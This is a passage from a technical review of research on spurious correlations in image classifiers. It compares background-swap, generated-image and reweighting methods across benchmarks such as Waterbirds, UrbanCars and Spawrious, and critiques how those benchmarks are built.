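The argument for counterfactual images concerns one spurious feature at a time. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) built the UrbanCars dataset to test what happens when there are two. Each picture shows a car in the centre and another object on the right. The label is whether the car is "urban" (such as a sedan or hatchback) or "country" (such as a truck or van). Urban cars usually appear in places like alleys, beside objects like fire hydrants or stop signs. Country cars usually appear on forest, field or desert roads, beside cows, horses or sheep.

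The background and the object each match the label in 95% of the 8,000 training images, independently of one another. Both match in 90.25% of the images, only one matches in 9.5%, and neither matches in 0.25%, or ten images per class. The test set contains every combination equally often.

Li and colleagues report how far accuracy on unusual images falls below average accuracy, which they weight by each group's share of the training set:

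| Training | Average accuracy | Drop, unusual background | Drop, unusual object | Drop, both unusual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.6% | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| GroupDRO, background labels only | 96.0% | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| GroupDRO, object labels only | 95.7% | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| GroupDRO, both labels | 91.6% | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| Chang and colleagues' altered images | 96.8% | 16.0 | −0.4 | 19.4 |
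| Last Layer Ensemble | 96.7% | 2.1 | 2.7 | 5.9 |

GroupDRO with background labels reduced the classifier's reliance on backgrounds but more than doubled the percentage-point drop for unusual objects. With object labels, the reverse happened. This is expected, because after the backgrounds are balanced, the object still matches the label 95% of the time and becomes the easiest remaining clue.

JTT gives more weight to images that an early network gets wrong, and its results depended on when that network stopped training. After one pass through the data, the network relied mostly on the background, and JTT reduced the drop for unusual backgrounds to 8.1 points but increased the drop for unusual objects to 13.3. After two passes, the network relied more on the object, and the drop was 23.3 points for unusual backgrounds and 5.3 for unusual objects.

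Li and colleagues also count Chang and colleagues' method as strengthening a shortcut, but the accuracy drop for unusual backgrounds grew by only 0.7 points, while accuracy on images where both the background and the accompanying object were unusual rose from 28.4% to 77.4%. This version of the method replaces everything outside the car's bounding box with noise, so it removes both the background and the accompanying object. Background swaps should have the same advantage if the mask excludes that object.

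Their evidence from ImageNet is also weaker. They found that many training photographs of cartons carry a Chinese watermark. Adding a similar watermark to every test photograph cut a ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%, but raised its accuracy on cartons by 40 points. In a further test, which retrained only the last layer, the watermark raised accuracy on cartons by 30 points after ordinary training and by 36 after training with swapped backgrounds. ImageNet has only 50 test photographs of cartons, so the six-point difference amounts to three images.

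#### A separate last layer for each edit

Li and colleagues designed Last Layer Ensemble to counter several known shortcuts. It trains one last layer on the original images and a separate one on each kind of edited image, all using the same internal features. Another layer estimates which kind of image the input is, and this estimate sets how much each last layer contributes to the prediction. On ImageNet, the ensemble had a background gap of 3.8 points, compared with 5.1 for a single last layer trained on all the edits.

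The method does not need shortcut labels for its training images, but someone has to list the shortcuts and supply an edit for each. That was impossible for the watermark until someone noticed it. For UrbanCars, Li and colleagues used exact masks of both the car and the object, and they used validation images labelled for both shortcuts to decide when to stop training.

#### Hair length after an edit to sex

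Jung and colleagues found the same effect with generated edits. They trained classifiers to recognise blond hair in CelebA and penalised them for representing a photograph differently from a version edited to change the person's sex. The edit was meant to leave hair length unchanged, although long hair is more common among women in CelebA.

| Training | Answer changes when sex is edited | Answer changes when hair length is edited | Largest gap between men and women |
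|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.3% | 15.3% | 47.1 |
| Penalty for differing representations | 2.5% | 20.4% | 51.0 |
| Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation | 4.4% | 10.9% | 13.2 |

The last column gives the largest percentage-point difference in how often men and women with the same true hair colour receive a particular answer. The penalty made the classifier less sensitive to sex but more sensitive to hair length, so this gap grew slightly. A less precise editor that also changed hair length might have avoided the increase.

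Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation, their remedy, uses an ordinarily trained network as a teacher. For a photograph $x$ and its edited version $x'$, it averages the teacher's feature vectors, $t = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(f_T(x) + f_T(x')\big)$, and trains a new network $f$ to match that average on both:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\lVert f(x)-t\rVert^2 + \lVert f(x')-t\rVert^2\Big).$$

The ordinary network depends less on hair length than the penalised one does, and averaging over the two versions presumably cancels much of what it encodes about sex. Overall accuracy fell from 95.5% to 93.1%.

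### How removing a spurious feature can lower accuracy

*Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (Khani and Liang, 2020) proves that a spurious feature can improve predictions even when the core features fully determine the label. The proof uses linear models with more features than training examples.

Suppose there are two core features, $z_1$ and $z_2$, and a spurious feature $s$:

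$$y = 2z_1 + 2z_2, \qquad s = z_1 + \alpha z_2.$$

We might think of $z_1$ as the shape of a bird's bill and $z_2$ as its feet, which the training photographs never show. The only training example has $z_1 = 1$ and $z_2 = 0$, so $s = 1$ and $y = 2$. Many sets of weights fit this example. Khani and Liang assume that training finds the set with the smallest sum of squares, as gradient descent tends to do.

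1. Without $s$, the model gives $z_1$ a weight of 2 and $z_2$ a weight of 0. The sum of squares is 4.
2. With $s$, it gives $z_1$ and $s$ a weight of 1 each, which fits equally well with a sum of squares of only 2.
3. Because $s$ includes $\alpha z_2$, the second model predicts $z_1 + s = 2z_1 + \alpha z_2$.

The second model in effect gives the unseen feature a weight of $\alpha$, while the first gives it a weight of 0. The true weight is 2, so removing $s$ increases the error when $\alpha$ is between 0 and 4 and reduces it when $\alpha$ is outside that range.

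Removing $s$ can affect groups differently. If we add a third core feature that is also missing from the training example, with $y = 2z_1 + 2z_2 + 2z_3$ and $s = z_1 + 2z_2 - 2z_3$, the model with $s$ predicts $2z_1 + 2z_2 - 2z_3$. Removing $s$ hurts groups that vary mainly in $z_2$, whose coefficient was exactly right, and helps groups that vary mainly in $z_3$, whose coefficient had the wrong sign.

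In this model, training on counterfactual images has the same effect as removing the spurious feature $s$. If two training examples have the same core features and label but different values $s$ and $s'$, fitting both requires $w(s - s') = 0$, where $w$ is the weight on the spurious feature. So $w$ must be zero, and even perfect edits can therefore make some predictions worse.

The model could also explain the results on UrbanCars. If the training example has two spurious features that both equal 1, the best weight is 2/3 for $z_1$ and for each spurious feature. Removing one spurious feature raises the weight on the other to 1.

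#### Earrings and lipstick

Khani and Liang tested this on photographs by training small networks on 1,000 CelebA portraits to predict whether a person was wearing lipstick. One version also received an input for whether the person was wearing earrings.

| Group | Share of people | With the earrings input | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% |
| Earrings only | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% |
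| Lipstick only | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% |
| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% |
| Everyone | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% |

Removing the input lowered average accuracy by one point and accuracy for people with both by almost 11 points, but it raised worst-group accuracy by nearly 26 points. Accuracy fell in the groups where earrings had helped predict the correct label. In a similar test on pairs of digits, the difference in accuracy shrank as the training set grew, which fits the argument because more examples leave fewer features unseen.

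In Khani and Liang's remedy, the network with the earrings input labels 50,000 unlabelled photographs, and a second network without that input trains on these labels as well as the original 1,000. The second network's average accuracy was 83.2%, and its accuracy for people with only earrings was 58.7%. It kept most of the benefit of including the earrings input and most of the benefit of removing it.

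### When the background is real evidence

Sauer and Geiger argue that a classifier should confidently recognise a purple cow on the moon. On this view, an animal's surroundings should not influence its label. Gao and colleagues take the opposite view for wildlife cameras, where the habitat helps to identify an animal that is blurred or half hidden. Khani and Liang likewise cite earlier work showing that when core features are noisy, even the best possible model needs spurious ones for full accuracy.

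The shape of a distant, blurred bird might indicate the right label only 60% of the time. If the background matches the label in 95% of such pictures at one location, a classifier that uses the background is 95% accurate on them, while one that uses only shape is 60% accurate. If the camera moves to a place where waterbirds and landbirds are equally common on land and on water, the background classifier's accuracy falls to 50%, while the shape classifier's stays at 60%.

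There is much less to disagree about when the picture is sharp. If the shape indicates the correct class 99% of the time and the background 95% of the time, the best classifier follows the shape when the two conflict. The purple cow argument applies to clear pictures and the blurred animal argument to unclear ones.

For unclear pictures, whether to break the link between animal and habitat depends on whether that link will hold where the classifier is used. If developers have good reason to expect it to, they can vary the background only among places where the species occurs, as Gao and colleagues did. If they do not know where the classifier will be used, breaking the link is safer, although it loses some accuracy on blurred animals in familiar places. That loss cannot be measured on Waterbirds, because the background is never useful evidence in its balanced test set.

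## Benchmarks built by pasting and the risk of circular evidence

Much of the evidence for background swaps comes from Waterbirds, a dataset that was itself made by pasting cut-out birds onto new backgrounds. A method that cuts out the same birds and pastes them onto other scenes repeats this procedure, so its success may not carry over to unedited photographs.

An edit counts as an intervention only if it produces the image that the original process would have produced with the new background. Waterbirds images were made by pasting cut-out birds onto backgrounds, so an editor with exact masks meets this condition almost to the pixel. In a photograph, the background also affects the bird's lighting, shadow, reflection and often its posture, and pasting changes none of these.

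The charge of circularity makes up three separate claims: the training images share editing traces with the test images, the benchmark's images are built to split cleanly into object and background, and a method's designers already know the only spurious feature.

### Shared editing traces

On Waterbirds, the training and test images share traces of pasting, because every bird has a pasted edge. The original training images have these edges too, so ERM and GroupDRO also learn from pasted birds. AutoBackSwap's composites also contain filled holes, which the test images lack. Filling the holes with scrambled pixels scored only about two points lower than using a trained inpainting network, so the method does not seem to need backgrounds that closely resemble those in the test. However, the benchmark cannot show whether ordinary photographs would need a better fill.

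Roder and Schweighofer also tested AutoBackSwap on Spawrious and Spurious Vehicles, two datasets whose images have no pasted edges. Worst-group accuracy was 10 to 38 points higher than with ordinary training on five of the six Spawrious tasks and about the same on the sixth. On Spurious Vehicles, it was 87.2%, compared with 9.5% for ordinary training. Shared edges are therefore not the main explanation for AutoBackSwap's success, because its advantage should then have disappeared on images without them. However, these two datasets are synthetic too.

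### Tests made by image generators

Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023), in *Spawrious*, wanted a harder test than Waterbirds, where balancing the two classes already removes much of the difficulty. They made 152,064 pictures of bulldogs, dachshunds, labradors and corgis in six settings, as follows:

1. A program fills in a prompt with a breed, a place, a time of day and sometimes a fur colour and a pose. Every prompt also asks for a close-up with cinematic lighting.
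2. Stable Diffusion 1.4 generates a picture from the prompt.
3. A captioning model describes the picture, and the program keeps it only if the caption contains required words such as "dog".

The last step removes pictures in which the generator left out the dog. Some breed labels may still be wrong, because a caption that mentions only a dog does not confirm the breed.

In the "one-to-one" tasks, each breed appears in its own usual setting in 97% of the images in one training set and 87% in another. The remaining images show all breeds in a shared setting. In the hard version, most training bulldogs are in the jungle and most training dachshunds are on mountains, but all the test bulldogs are on mountains. In the "many-to-many" tasks, two breeds share one pair of settings and the other two share another. Every training image follows this pattern, and the pairs of breeds swap settings at test.

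Lynch and colleagues chose the combinations for each difficulty level based on how well ERM did, so its low scores on the harder versions partly reflect that choice. Roder and Schweighofer found that the paper and the released code assign different many-to-many combinations to the same difficulty level. They followed the code, so their "hard" task may differ from the one in another paper.

Roder and Schweighofer generated the Spurious Vehicles images themselves with FLUX.1-schnell. The dataset shows sedans, minivans, SUVs and pickup trucks in urban, highway, rural and off-road settings, with 256 pictures of each combination. Half of the 4,096 pictures are for testing. The prompts keep the framing and viewing angle consistent. The task is many-to-many, so there are no exceptions to upweight, and GroupDRO's worst-group accuracy of 4.8% is unsurprising.

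In both datasets, the same generator made the training and test images. A network can do well by learning what that generator's corgis look like, which may differ from how corgis look in photographs. The results are good evidence that background swaps make a classifier rely less on the background in one generator's pictures, but little evidence that they do so in photographs.

When a method adds generated images to an ordinary training set, the network may learn to treat real and synthetic images differently. The original images in Spawrious are also synthetic, so testing on it could hide this failure.

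### How cleanly objects come apart from backgrounds

Counts from Yadav and colleagues show how much easier it is to edit Waterbirds images than ordinary photographs. Their program makes four new versions of each training image, so each dataset would grow to five times its original size if the program always found the animal.

| Dataset | Original training images | Images after editing, including originals | Share of the fivefold maximum |
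|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 4,795 | 23,780 | 99% |
| NICO++, foxes and wolves | 2,006 | 8,326 | 83% |
| MetaShift, cats and dogs | 1,123 | 4,003 | 71% |

For dogs with bikes in MetaShift, the share was only 55%. Generated benchmarks are closer to Waterbirds in this respect. The segmentation model SAM 3 missed the dog in fewer than 0.1% of the Spawrious images that Roder and Schweighofer processed, as expected when every prompt asks for a close-up. The claim about clean separation is therefore correct, and published results on these benchmarks probably understate how often editing fails.

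Luo and colleagues make a related point about groups. They say that the spurious features in Waterbirds are artificial and match the labelled groups neatly, while those in CelebA and MetaShift are more varied. They compared two ways of refitting a classifier's last layer, using either real validation images balanced by group or generated images balanced by cluster:

| Images used for the refit | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
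|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 89.7% | 62.8% | 69.5% |
| Generated, best of three set sizes | 88.6% | 82.6% | 73.4% |

Real images gave higher worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, and generated ones did on CelebA and MetaShift. But Luo and colleagues left out DFR's penalty on large weights and its averaging over repeated draws, which matter most when the balanced set is a small random sample. They also list results for DFR as published, 88.3% on CelebA and 72.8% on MetaShift. By those figures, real images do better on CelebA and about as well as generated ones on MetaShift. The change in ranking may therefore be due more to the simplified refit than to the datasets.

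### Knowing the spurious feature in advance

The only planted spurious feature in Waterbirds is the background, which is exactly what a background swap changes. Roder and Schweighofer acknowledge that AutoBackSwap does not address spurious features on the object itself. UrbanCars is a fairer test in this respect because it has two shortcuts, and Li and colleagues found that suppressing one of them can increase a model's reliance on the other.

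The validation set also provides information about the spurious feature. Roder and Schweighofer used average validation accuracy to decide when to stop training, to avoid using information about backgrounds. But the validation set divides each kind of bird equally between land and water, so even average accuracy is higher for classifiers that ignore the background. They also looked at worst-group accuracy when choosing other settings. All the methods they compared had this advantage, but a developer without such a validation set would not. If the validation images had the same mix as the training images, a rule that used only the background would score 95%.

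Yadav and colleagues' prompts for Waterbirds also cover both land and water backgrounds. Their experiment on foxes and wolves is more demanding because its prompts leave out the settings in the test images.

### Wrong labels in Waterbirds

Some of the bird labels are also wrong. Asgari Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues (*MaskTune*, 2022) found land birds labelled as waterbirds, released a corrected version of the dataset and reran the methods they compared. The old labels remain in use. A species list in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Evidence Misgrounding in Multimodal Knowledge Editing* (2026) marks the eastern towhee, western meadowlark and western wood pewee as waterbirds, although it marks the green-tailed towhee as a landbird.

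The dataset has 11,788 images of 200 species, or about 59 per species, so these three species supply about 7% of the waterbird images. A zero-shot model that recognises every species but uses the ordinary meaning of "waterbird" would lose about 7 points in both waterbird groups. A trained network can learn the wrong labels, but only from about 70 training images, of which three or four show the bird on land. Many of its mistakes on these species will probably be in the group of waterbirds on land, which is often the worst group. Differences of one or two points between the best methods could therefore reflect how well each learned the wrong labels for these three species.

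### What pasting makes possible

Pasting lets the people who build a test put the same kinds of birds on both backgrounds equally often and set how strongly bird and background are linked. They can also make rare groups, such as waterbirds in forests, as large as the supply of bird images allows, without having to find photographs of those combinations.

This control also lets researchers check their measurements. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, wanted to measure how much of a benchmark's difficulty comes from the spurious feature. They compared a reweighted network $M_{\text{RW}}$ with an ordinarily trained one $M_{\text{ERM}}$ on the images $X_w$ and labels $Y_w$ of the worst test group:

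$$K = \log \frac{P(Y_w \mid X_w, M_{\text{RW}})}{P(Y_w \mid X_w, M_{\text{ERM}})}.$$

A high $K$ means that reweighting makes the correct labels much more probable, so the spurious feature accounts for much of the difficulty. In tests on altered versions of Waterbirds, $K$ changed as expected. Strengthening the link between bird type and background raised it, as did adding noise to the birds, while adding noise to the backgrounds lowered it. Ordinary photographs would not have allowed such a precise check.

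Defenders of Waterbirds can also argue that a method that fails there is unlikely to work elsewhere. This is persuasive for pasting methods, because no dataset suits them better, but less so for other methods, because results often differ between benchmarks.

### Whether benchmarks agree

Bell and colleagues first compared published results for 22 methods. Worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds and CelebA were only mildly correlated, and those on Waterbirds and NICO++ were negatively correlated. DFR ranked first on Waterbirds but second to last on NICO++.

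They then proposed three requirements for a useful benchmark. Ordinary training should do much worse on some groups than on others, different methods should get different scores, and the benchmark should agree most with others that have a similar $K$. The table gives some of their measurements, with the standard deviation showing how unevenly ordinary training performed across groups:

| Benchmark | $K$ | Standard deviation across groups, in points | Best worst-group accuracy |
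|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.6 | 87.8% |
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.7 | 87.0% |
| Citybirds | 1.32 | 15.6 | 90.5% |
| MetaShift, indoors and outdoors | 0.18 | 9.8 | 80.0% |
| ImageNet-9, original images | −0.01 | 0.7 | 78.2% |
| NICO++ | −0.47 | 11.1 | 37.8% |

Waterbirds met all three requirements for ranking methods by worst-group accuracy, and ImageNet-9 met none. This does not invalidate ImageNet-9's background gap, which compares edited versions of the images.

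NICO++ is difficult, but its negative $K$ suggests that the spurious feature is not the main reason. NICO++ and Waterbirds may therefore disagree only because they measure different things. However, $K$ depends on reweighting, so it is not very informative about a dataset where every training image follows the spurious correlation.

Waterbirds and Citybirds scored highest on agreement with similar benchmarks. But Bell and colleagues made Citybirds as a copy of Waterbirds with urban and rural scenes, so part of that agreement probably comes from building the two datasets in the same way. None of the methods they name pastes or generates backgrounds, so we can't tell from the comparison whether Waterbirds gives inflated scores to methods that do.

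Even within one benchmark, the ranking of methods can change with the size of the network. When Lynch and colleagues tested six methods on Spawrious, MMD-AAE had the highest average accuracy with a small network, at 71.9%. With a larger network it scored 70.2%, the same as ordinary training and about seven points behind the best method.

### Tests made of photographs

Tests on unedited photographs avoid pasted edges and generator styles, but they have weaknesses of their own. One is size. The table shows how much chance alone could move a worst-group score, given the number of test images in the smallest group:

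| Test | Images in the smallest test group | Assumed accuracy | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 642 | 92.5% | ±2.0 points |
| CelebA | 180 | 85% | ±5.2 points |
| MetaShift, cats and dogs with shelves | 201 | 80% | ±5.5 points |
| NICO++, foxes and wolves | 113 | 87% | ±6.2 points |

Comparing two methods on the same images reduces this uncertainty but does not remove it, so a 3-point lead over a rival method on MetaShift is not convincing, although a 20-point gain over ordinary training is.

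The MetaShift task with shelves comes from *Discover and Cure* (2023). Its validation set has 34 cats and 47 dogs, so getting one more cat right or wrong changes the accuracy on cats by about 3 points. Published results also do not all use the same training images, since Luo and colleagues list 1,024 and Yadav and colleagues list 1,123.

NICO++ sorts photographs by object and context. In Yadav and colleagues' subset, foxes and wolves both appear in all four training contexts: grass, outdoor, rock and water. A rule that uses only the context would be right on 63% of the training images, compared with 55% for always answering "wolf". Because context is only weakly linked to the animal, the test mostly measures how well a classifier performs in new contexts.

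The context labels also overlap, since a fox on grass is outdoors too and the grass may be autumnal. The test contexts are "autumn" and "dim". Dim light falls on the animal as well as its surroundings, so swapping the background can't reproduce it.

SpuCo Animals has more images and a stronger link between class and background. SpuCo's *Overview* describes it as a large dataset curated from ImageNet. Qraitem and colleagues note that 95% of the images in each of its four classes have the usual background. For a version with only dogs, *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) lists 10,000 training images in each common group and 500 in each rare one.

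This benchmark is much harder than Waterbirds. *Invariant Learning via Probability of Sufficient and Necessary Causes* (2023) reports a worst-group accuracy of 8.3% for ordinary training, 36.7% for GroupDRO and 41.1% for balancing the groups. Both remedies lowered average accuracy from 80% to about 50%. One drawback is that ImageNet pretraining may have included some of the test photographs.

Other tests use images that contain the spurious feature but not the object. *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses Spurious ImageNet, which has photographs of things like bird feeders and graffiti that classifiers mistake for one of 100 ImageNet classes. Such photographs can show that a classifier relies on the feeder, but not whether it would recognise the bird away from one.

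### Designing a test that is not circular

Chang and colleagues' altered images helped much more on Waterbirds than on camera-trap photographs, but the two tests also differ in their animals, their measures and the usefulness of their backgrounds, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of pasting. A better test would work as follows:

1. Collect unedited photographs that show every class in every setting, from sources that did not supply the training images. For a margin of ±2 points at 90% accuracy, the smallest group needs about 860 photographs.
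2. Have two people label the object and the setting independently, and report results separately for photographs on which they disagree.
3. Fix the masks, prompts and training settings before anyone working on the method sees the test settings. Use validation images with the same mix of groups as the training set.
4. Train the rival methods on the same photographs with the same amount of tuning. Include a version that swaps backgrounds only within each class, which adds the same editing traces but keeps the spurious link.
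5. Cut the objects out of the test photographs and paste them onto the other settings, then test every classifier on both the photographs and the composites. If background swaps add 20 points on the composites but only 5 on the photographs, three-quarters of the gain on composites does not carry over.

If an object is portable, such as a tool or toy, a photographer can take a picture of the same object in each setting. The second photograph shows what a perfect edit of the first would look like, including the changes in light, shadow and reflection, so researchers can compare the edited image with it directly.

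## Generated counterfactuals compared with reweighting and balanced real data

Until someone runs such a test, worst-group accuracies on the familiar benchmarks are the best evidence. How generated images compare with reweighting depends mainly on whether the developer already has images in which a label appears without its usual spurious feature.

The table lists each method's scores and the group labels it used. Most of the methods appeared in earlier sections. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduces POTER, a reweighting method.

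| Method | New images | Group labels on training images | Group labels on validation images | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GroupDRO | None | Yes | Yes, for tuning | 91.6% | 88.9% | 67.1% |
| JTT | None | No | Yes, for tuning | 86.7% | 81.1% | 64.6% |
| DFR | None | No | Yes, for tuning and refitting | 92.9% | 88.3% | 72.8% |
| POTER | None | No | Yes, for computing weights | 90.9% | 90.4% | – |
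| Decompose-and-Compose | Recombined | No | Yes, for tuning | 92.3% | 81.9% | 78.3% |
| AutoBackSwap | Recombined | No | Some, for choosing settings | 93.0% | – | – |
| Diffusion Driven Balancing | Repainted objects | No | Yes, for tuning and possibly for learning tokens | 93.0% | 85.8% | 81.2% |
| Yadav and colleagues' method | Repainted backgrounds | Yes | Yes | 92.5% | – | 81.7% |
| SAGE | Generated | No | No | 89.5% | 85.7% | 79.1% |

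Yadav and colleagues list the GroupDRO scores for Waterbirds and MetaShift. Luo and colleagues list the other GroupDRO scores and the scores for JTT, DFR and Decompose-and-Compose. The remaining scores come from the papers that introduced the methods.

### When some minority images exist

Generated images have no clear advantage on Waterbirds and CelebA, which both contain a few images that break the spurious correlation. On Waterbirds, the worst-group error is 7.0% for Diffusion Driven Balancing, 7.1% for DFR and 25.4% for ordinary training. If the worst group is one of the two waterbird groups, each with 642 test images, the difference between the first two methods is less than one image. On CelebA, the error is 11.7% for DFR, 14.2% for Diffusion Driven Balancing and 57.8% for ordinary training. The difference between DFR and Diffusion Driven Balancing is about four or five of the 180 blond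 men in the test set.

Yadav and colleagues report similar results. On Waterbirds, their method scores 92.5% and DFR scores 92.3%. On foxes and wolves from NICO++, where both animals appear in every training setting, the scores are 87.4% and 87.3%, and both vary by almost 4 points between runs. Without representation matching, their generated backgrounds score 2 points lower on Waterbirds than GroupDRO trained only on real images.

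Even GroupDRO may be more elaborate than necessary. Idrissi and colleagues found that subsampling or reweighting the groups matched the best methods of 2021, trained faster and added no settings to tune. Scores collected in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) are consistent with this. Resampling reached 77.7% on Waterbirds and 87.4% on CelebA, within two points of GroupDRO's 78.6% and 89.0%. Resampling is therefore a sensible first step for a developer who has group labels, before using a generator.

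Reweighting has also improved since then. POTER looks at individual images instead of whole groups. It starts with a reference set of real validation images from the minority groups and calculates the cheapest way to move the training images' feature vectors onto those of the reference set, matching each class only with itself. For every training image $i$, this gives a number $f_i$ that measures how much the total cost would rise if the image counted slightly more. The weight of the image is then

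$$w_i = \frac{\exp(-f_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(-f_j/\tau)},$$

where $\tau$ controls how unequal the weights are. Ordinary training with these weights completes the method.

On Waterbirds, POTER gives the 56 images of waterbirds on land an average weight of 10.2, compared with an overall average of 1. Weighting by group size would give each of them 21.4, so POTER depends less heavily on them. Their weights also vary, with the middle half between 0.9 and 16.1. A waterbird on water with some land in view receives more weight than one on open water. Jo and colleagues call POTER the best of the methods that use group labels only for validation, but their Waterbirds comparison leaves out the standard version of DFR, which scores higher.

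Park and colleagues instead add a penalty to worst-group training. The penalty is designed to make the last layer rely less on directions in which the same class differs between backgrounds, and more on directions in which the classes differ on the same background. The method requires group labels for the training images. It reached 91.2% on Waterbirds and 91.4% on CelebA, where it beat every generative method in the table by more than 5 points.

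### Why the same method gets different scores

Differences of a point or two between methods mean little, because the same method's score can vary widely between papers. The table gives the lowest and highest worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds across six recent papers. AFR, like DFR, refits only the last layer, but gives more weight to images the original network classified badly.

| Method | Lowest | Listed by | Highest | Listed by |
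|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 62.6% | Jo and colleagues | 74.9% | Roder and Schweighofer |
| GroupDRO | 78.6% | Park and colleagues | 91.6% | Yadav and colleagues |
| AFR | 78.6% | Roder and Schweighofer | 90.4% | Yazdan Parast and colleagues |
| DFR | 90.7% | Roder and Schweighofer | 92.9% | Yazdan Parast and colleagues |
| Diffusion Driven Balancing | 88.4% | Yadav and colleagues | 93.0% | Yazdan Parast and colleagues |

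Model selection is one reason GroupDRO's scores differ between papers. Roder and Schweighofer used average validation accuracy to decide when to stop training, and GroupDRO then reached only 82.2%. AutoBackSwap beats that score by almost 11 points, but it beats Yadav and colleagues' figure for GroupDRO by 1.4. DFR's scores vary least, perhaps because there is little left to tune once the network is frozen.

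Some papers also use more group information than their tables suggest. Yazdan Parast and colleagues give DFR two ticks for validation labels, because it both trains and tunes on the labelled images, and give their own method one. But their method learns its tokens from 20 to 40 minority images per class, which they took either from the training images with the highest loss or from the validation set, using its group labels. In the second case, their method, like DFR, trains on labelled validation images.

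They also tried 11 options for the share of images to repaint and 10 for the extra weight on the repainted images, and compared the resulting combinations, at least 110 in all, by worst-group validation accuracy. A team that reruns the method with less searching will probably get a lower score.

Chance also affects these results. The reported variation of 0.1 points in Diffusion Driven Balancing's 93.0% covers only repeated training on one set of generated images. When Yazdan Parast and colleagues changed the number of examples used to learn the tokens, they got 90.5% with 10, 89.9% with 20, 93.0% with 30 and 90.3% with 40. There is no obvious reason for 30 to beat both 20 and 40, so much of the difference is probably luck. The four results average 90.9%, two points below DFR. This makes the 88.4% from Yadav and colleagues, which varied by 1.8 points between runs, less surprising.

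Many papers also copy scores for competing methods from earlier publications instead of retraining those methods, so the scores may come from different software, settings or data. Even the Waterbirds training set varies in size. Yadav and colleagues list 4,756 images instead of 4,795.

### When no minority images exist

The differences are much larger when every training image follows the usual pattern. Let $P$ be the set of groups that are present in training. Reweighting minimises

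$$\sum_{g \in P} w_g L_g(f)$$

for some choice of weights $w_g$. If $P$ contains only landbirds on land and waterbirds on water, a classifier that follows the background perfectly has almost no loss in either group. The sum is then close to zero whatever the weights are, just as it is for a classifier that follows the bird. Changing the weights gives no reason to prefer one classifier to the other. GroupDRO has the same problem because the highest group loss is also close to zero.

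Roder and Schweighofer tested this by removing both minority groups from the Waterbirds training set:

| Method | Worst-group accuracy, all groups in training | Worst-group accuracy, no minority groups |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.9% | 33.4% |
| GroupDRO | 82.2% | 27.6% |
| AFR | 78.6% | 22.2% |
| DFR | 90.7% | 15.1% |
| Chang and colleagues' altered images | 85.7% | 79.1% |
| AutoBackSwap | 93.0% | 92.2% |

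AutoBackSwap has a worst-group error of 7.8%, compared with 66.6% for ordinary training. It beats the next-best method, which also edits images, by 13.1 points. All the reweighting methods do worse than ordinary training. For GroupDRO the difference is not much larger than the variation between runs, but for DFR it is 18 points. One possible reason is DFR's penalty on large weights, which favours a few strong features. If the background always matches the label, the refit can drop the bird's features without fitting the data any worse.

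The 15.1% may reflect the images used for refitting. DFR needs a balanced set that contains the missing groups, and these images presumably lacked them too. Kirichenko and colleagues' tests on grey backgrounds suggest that a network trained without those groups still learns a lot about birds. A developer who can find a small balanced set of real photographs might therefore recover much of the lost accuracy by refitting the last layer. AutoBackSwap's large advantage applies to developers who have no such photographs.

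#### Dogs and vehicles

Spawrious and Spurious Vehicles allow a similar comparison. Roder and Schweighofer report these worst-group accuracies:

| Task | Exceptions in training | Ordinary training | GroupDRO | DFR | Chang and colleagues | AutoBackSwap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one, easy | Some | 89.1% | 91.9% | 89.6% | 93.3% | 88.9% |
| One-to-one, medium | Some | 34.5% | 54.9% | 45.2% | 70.4% | 72.5% |
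| One-to-one, hard | Some | 71.7% | 80.1% | 64.5% | 74.9% | 81.4% |
| Many-to-many, easy | None | 81.1% | 77.6% | 75.8% | 89.5% | 92.6% |
| Many-to-many, medium | None | 50.7% | 47.3% | 49.8% | 77.8% | 78.0% |
| Many-to-many, hard | None | 51.3% | 47.1% | 39.1% | 66.7% | 64.3% |
| Spurious Vehicles | None | 9.5% | 4.8% | 9.2% | 87.5% | 87.2% |

GroupDRO beats ordinary training on all three tasks that have exceptions and does worse than ordinary training on all four that have none. AutoBackSwap leads GroupDRO by 15 to 31 points on the many-to-many tasks and by 82 points on Spurious Vehicles. On the one-to-one tasks, it leads by 18 points on the medium version, and the two methods are within 3 points of each other on the other two.

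Chang and colleagues' method performs about as well as AutoBackSwap on most of these tasks, though it used a full set of masks, while AutoBackSwap used only 400 labelled examples on Spawrious. The advantage over reweighting therefore seems to come from separating object and background rather than from one particular method of doing so.

#### Cats and dogs

The MetaShift task with shelves also has no exceptions to the spurious correlation in its training data, which probably explains why edited and generated images do better there than on Waterbirds or CelebA. The four methods that use new images score between 78.3% and 81.7%, and the three reweighting methods score between 64.6% and 72.8%. Diffusion Driven Balancing leads DFR by 8.4 points, which is more than the test's margin of error, although Yadav and colleagues report a lead of only 5.4 points.

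On MetaShift, Decompose-and-Compose reaches 78.3% by recombining parts of existing photographs. By these figures, using a diffusion model instead adds at most about 3 points, a difference that could be due to chance.

### When generated images replace a balanced real set

Instead of adding generated images to the training set, a developer can use them to refit the last layer. SAGE does this, and Luo and colleagues compared the results with a refit on real validation images, using the same network trained on the original photographs:

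| Dataset | Real images | Accuracy | Generated images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
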